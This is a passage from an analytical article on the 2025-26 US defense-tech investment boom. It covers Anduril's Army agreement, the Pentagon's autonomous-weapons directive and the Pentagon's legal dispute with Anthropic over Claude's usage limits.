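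PitchBook includes "dual-use" companies, some of which sell mainly to civilians. Wandzilak notes that five of the ten largest deals in its second-quarter count went to companies outside the defense-specific segments, among them Groq, which designs AI chips, and Helion, which is trying to build a fusion power plant. Other data firms define the sector differently and get much smaller totals. The research firm CB Insights also includes dual-use companies but classifies them differently. Struta (2026), of S&P Global, counted $29 billion for 2025, nearly three times the total for 2020.

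| Period | PitchBook | Narrower counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 to 2023 | $108 billion in total | |
| 2024 | $27.2 billion | $7.3 billion (CB Insights) |
| 2025 | $49.1 billion | $17.9 billion (CB Insights); $29 billion (S&P Global) |
| First half of 2026 | $35.4 billion | $14.6 billion (Crunchbase) |

Tech Times' *Defense Tech Funding Smashes Records* (2026) gives the same $14.6 billion for the first five months of the year, compared with $9.6 billion in all of 2025. The firms' estimates of the boom's size differ by a factor of two or more, but Stanford's claim that defense technology was attracting more capital than ever is true by every estimate.

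His explanation for it is less well supported. Investors put in $17 billion in the first quarter of 2025, three times as much as in the same quarter of 2024, but Trump did not promise a trillion-dollar defense budget until April 7, 2025. Investors may have expected him to spend more on defense from the moment he won the election, but they could not have been responding to that promise.

Investors were also putting much more money into other sectors. American companies of all kinds raised $412.7 billion in the first half of 2026, 29% more than in the whole of 2025 (Axios, 2026). That is more than two and a half times the average pace of 2025, while defense investment in PitchBook's count ran at less than one and a half times its 2025 pace. The two counts may not cover the same countries, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that defense's share of investment fell in 2026 even as the amount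 invested in it set records. Some of the money at Tech Week was probably there because venture capital in general was booming.

### Anduril's agreement and the 1%

Anduril, a nine-year-old maker of autonomous weapons and military software, made the year's biggest sale by a defense startup. In March 2026 the Army signed an agreement with the company worth up to $20 billion. According to Wandzilak, who cites the trade publication DefenseScoop, the agreement merged about 120 contracts into one and set prices in advance, so the Army can place new orders without holding a competition each time.

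The $20 billion is a ceiling on those orders. The Army has not promised to spend it, and some of it replaces business Anduril already had. If the Army spent all of it over ten years, the average would be $2 billion a year, less than half of 1% of the Pentagon's annual contracts. The Army would still be a very large customer for Anduril, which aims for revenue of about $4.3 billion in 2026.

Despite the investment boom, the 15 highest-valued defense startups received less than 1% of the Pentagon's contract dollars in the last fiscal year, according to Fore's article, which credits the finding to The Wall Street Journal. Their share had been growing, and the dollar amount had tripled since 2022. Fore wrote in July, when the last full fiscal year was the one that ended in September 2025, so the figure does not include any orders under the Anduril agreement.

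A few defense startups are selling much more than they used to, but they still make up a very small share of the market. Investors are paying for the growth they hope will follow. Anduril's valuation of $61 billion is about 14 times its target revenue for 2026, which makes sense only if sales keep growing quickly for years. In *The defense tech boom has become a bubble*, Garfinkle (2026) warned in July that the sector was already in a bubble or would be soon. FitzGerald sees little point in trying to decide whether a collapse is coming, but he describes investors growing uneasy and startups struggling to make their money last while they wait for production contracts.

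### Three possible causes of higher profits

The founders and funders Burke heard expected a hands-off government to raise profits in defense. The administration has lightened the rules on AI, but at the same time the Pentagon is spending more and trying to buy faster. Only the lighter rules are hands-off in the sense used in Burke's story, so the claim depends on how much of the boom those rules explain.

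The war with Iran that began in late February 2026 had cost the United States $37.5 billion by July, according to Fore, and used up thousands of expensive munitions. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Pentagon was turning to venture-backed startups to help rebuild its stockpiles quickly. Senior officials summoned Anduril, the aircraft software company Shield AI and the cruise missile startup CoAspire, among others, to a meeting about this effort. The government was telling companies what it wanted and offering to pay for it, rather than leaving them alone.

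More defense spending does not guarantee investors a profit. Despite the war and the record budget request, Northrop Grumman's shares had fallen by more than 30% by late July, and Lockheed Martin's by nearly 13%. An investment banker told Fore that share prices already reflected much of the good news. Startups whose valuations assume several more years of rising budgets could also lose value.

Faster purchasing matters more to a startup than to Lockheed, because a startup can run out of cash while it waits. Fore cites a government audit that found the Pentagon's largest programs took more than 12 years on average to deliver anything new. By contrast, Wandzilak reports that Saronic, which makes autonomous boats, went from a prototype to a $392 million Navy production contract in less than a year. He thinks changes in how the Pentagon buys explain the boom better than technology or politics.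 That seems too strong, since the Pentagon's leaders are political appointees who chose to make those changes. But the contracts he cites show that some companies now get production orders much sooner.

The founders may have had purchasing in mind when they praised a hands-off government. If so, their claim is quite plausible, since removing steps from a contract competition is a kind of deregulation. Many such steps remained in November, when the heads of Shield AI and Second Front Systems appeared at a Fortune event in Detroit. *‘If you don’t act now, it will be existential’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) identifies the Pentagon's own "Industrial Age" bureaucracy as the obstacle in its headline.

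Lighter AI rules are the least convincing of the three causes. The reporting requirement in Biden's order applied to developers of very large models, and he dealt with military AI in a separate memorandum. California's law is also aimed at frontier developers. Neither was likely to have much effect on a company making autonomous boats, so it gained little when Trump repealed Biden's order and attacked laws like California's.

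The European Union has much stricter AI rules than the United States, but European startups in defense, security and resilience raised a record $8.7 billion in 2025, 55% more than the year before, according to Wandzilak. The EU's AI Act exempts systems made purely for military use, which helps explain why the rules did not prevent this growth. American defense startups therefore probably did not need a light-touch policy on civilian AI to attract money.

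The accord cannot have caused the boom, because Trump signed it on September 29 and the investment figures end in June. Anduril, Shield AI and Saronic did not sign it and have no obligations under it. It affects them indirectly, through delays to the frontier models that some defense startups build on. A lighter approach reduces those delays but leaves startups more exposed if a model turns out to be unsafe.

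Lax rules may do more for companies that also sell to civilians. A chip designer such as Groq benefits when AI companies expand quickly, whether or not the Pentagon buys its chips. PitchBook counts that growth as investment in defense technology. The panel's claim is therefore partly true of the sector when it is defined most broadly, but much less so of companies whose main business is weapons.

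### The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons

Neither the accord nor the repeal of Biden's order changed the separate rules for military AI. The most important for drone makers is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further human action.

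The directive allows such weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not say that a person must approve each attack. The weapons must pass realistic tests, and senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops use them. Some kinds are exempt from that review, including systems that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles while a person supervises. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

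A company may therefore need more than a working product and a willing buyer. A startup could finish a drone that finds its own targets and then wait while three senior officials decide whether the military may use it. A check by the company's own staff can't replace their approval. This review is much more intrusive than the accord, although the Pentagon is policing itself in the sense that no outside body approves its weapons.

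The 2023 version of the directive was still in force at the end of February 2026, when OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon cited it by date. The directive is department policy, so the Secretary of Defense can change it without a vote in Congress, though a 2023 law requires him to tell the defense committees within 30 days. Loosening it would help makers of autonomous weapons far more than anything in the accord.

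### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. Its AI office later gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security customers. As a form of self-policing, it kept two safety rules that barred the Pentagon from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

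In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses", according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models* (2026). In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to include similar language in its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, reports that Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him three days to accept, and that Anthropic refused on February 26.

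The two positions differed more than their wording suggests, because no American statute bans autonomous weapons and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive. Allowing "all lawful uses" would have let the Pentagon decide how large a role Claude could play in choosing targets, while Anthropic's clause would still have applied even if the Pentagon changed the directive.

On March 3 Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government keep a supplier out of its systems for reasons such as spying or sabotage. The Pentagon canceled its contracts with Anthropic, ordered Claude's removal within 180 days and barred other contractors from subcontracting to the company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic told the court that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in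 contracts. It also pointed out that the Pentagon had contradicted itself by calling Claude a danger while requiring the company to keep supplying it for up to six months.

Because Hegseth had invoked two different supply-chain laws, Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on August 27, calling the ban "illegal and baseless". By then the government had conceded that Anthropic could not secretly access Claude once the Pentagon was running it. But on September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the exclusion under the other law by two votes to one. The majority found that weighing the risks of a new technology was the Secretary's responsibility.

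Four days later Amodei stood with Trump at the White House and signed the accord. One arm of the government was accepting Anthropic's promise to police itself while another was defending in court its decision to punish the company for a limit the company had set. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who later became a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, had a part in both. In early September he had restated that Anthropic was a supply chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

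The Pentagon has a reasonable argument about who should decide how the country fights. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, said a company cannot expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Voters cannot remove Anthropic's chief executive as they can a president. If a supplier's terms might stop a system from working mid-operation, a commander has good reason to want a different supplier.

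That argument justifies buying from someone else, but it is a much weaker justification for a label meant for spies and saboteurs, or for an order that stops other companies from using Claude in their Pentagon work. Anthropic had told the department openly what it would not allow. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. That is the losing side's description, but the worry is sound, because almost any supplier that insists on a condition could become a "risk" in this sense.

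On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not answered by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree. Morse based the prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favored the executive branch, which is a small sample. Until the court acts, the panel's decision stands and the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

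The dispute suggests that a hands-off government is not necessarily good for defense companies. The Pentagon could press Anthropic without a regulation because it was a customer and could take its business away. A startup that had built military software on Claude could no longer use Claude in Pentagon work, although the startup had done nothing wrong and no AI law had changed.

Anthropic could afford to refuse because most of its customers are elsewhere, but many defense startups don't have that choice. According to Axios' *Defense tech gets reprieve from Iran war ceasefire* (2026), venture capitalists used to avoid the sector partly because they did not want a company to depend on one main buyer. A drone maker that gets nine-tenths of its revenue from the Pentagon is free to write its own safety rules, but it will find it very hard to keep one that the Pentagon dislikes.
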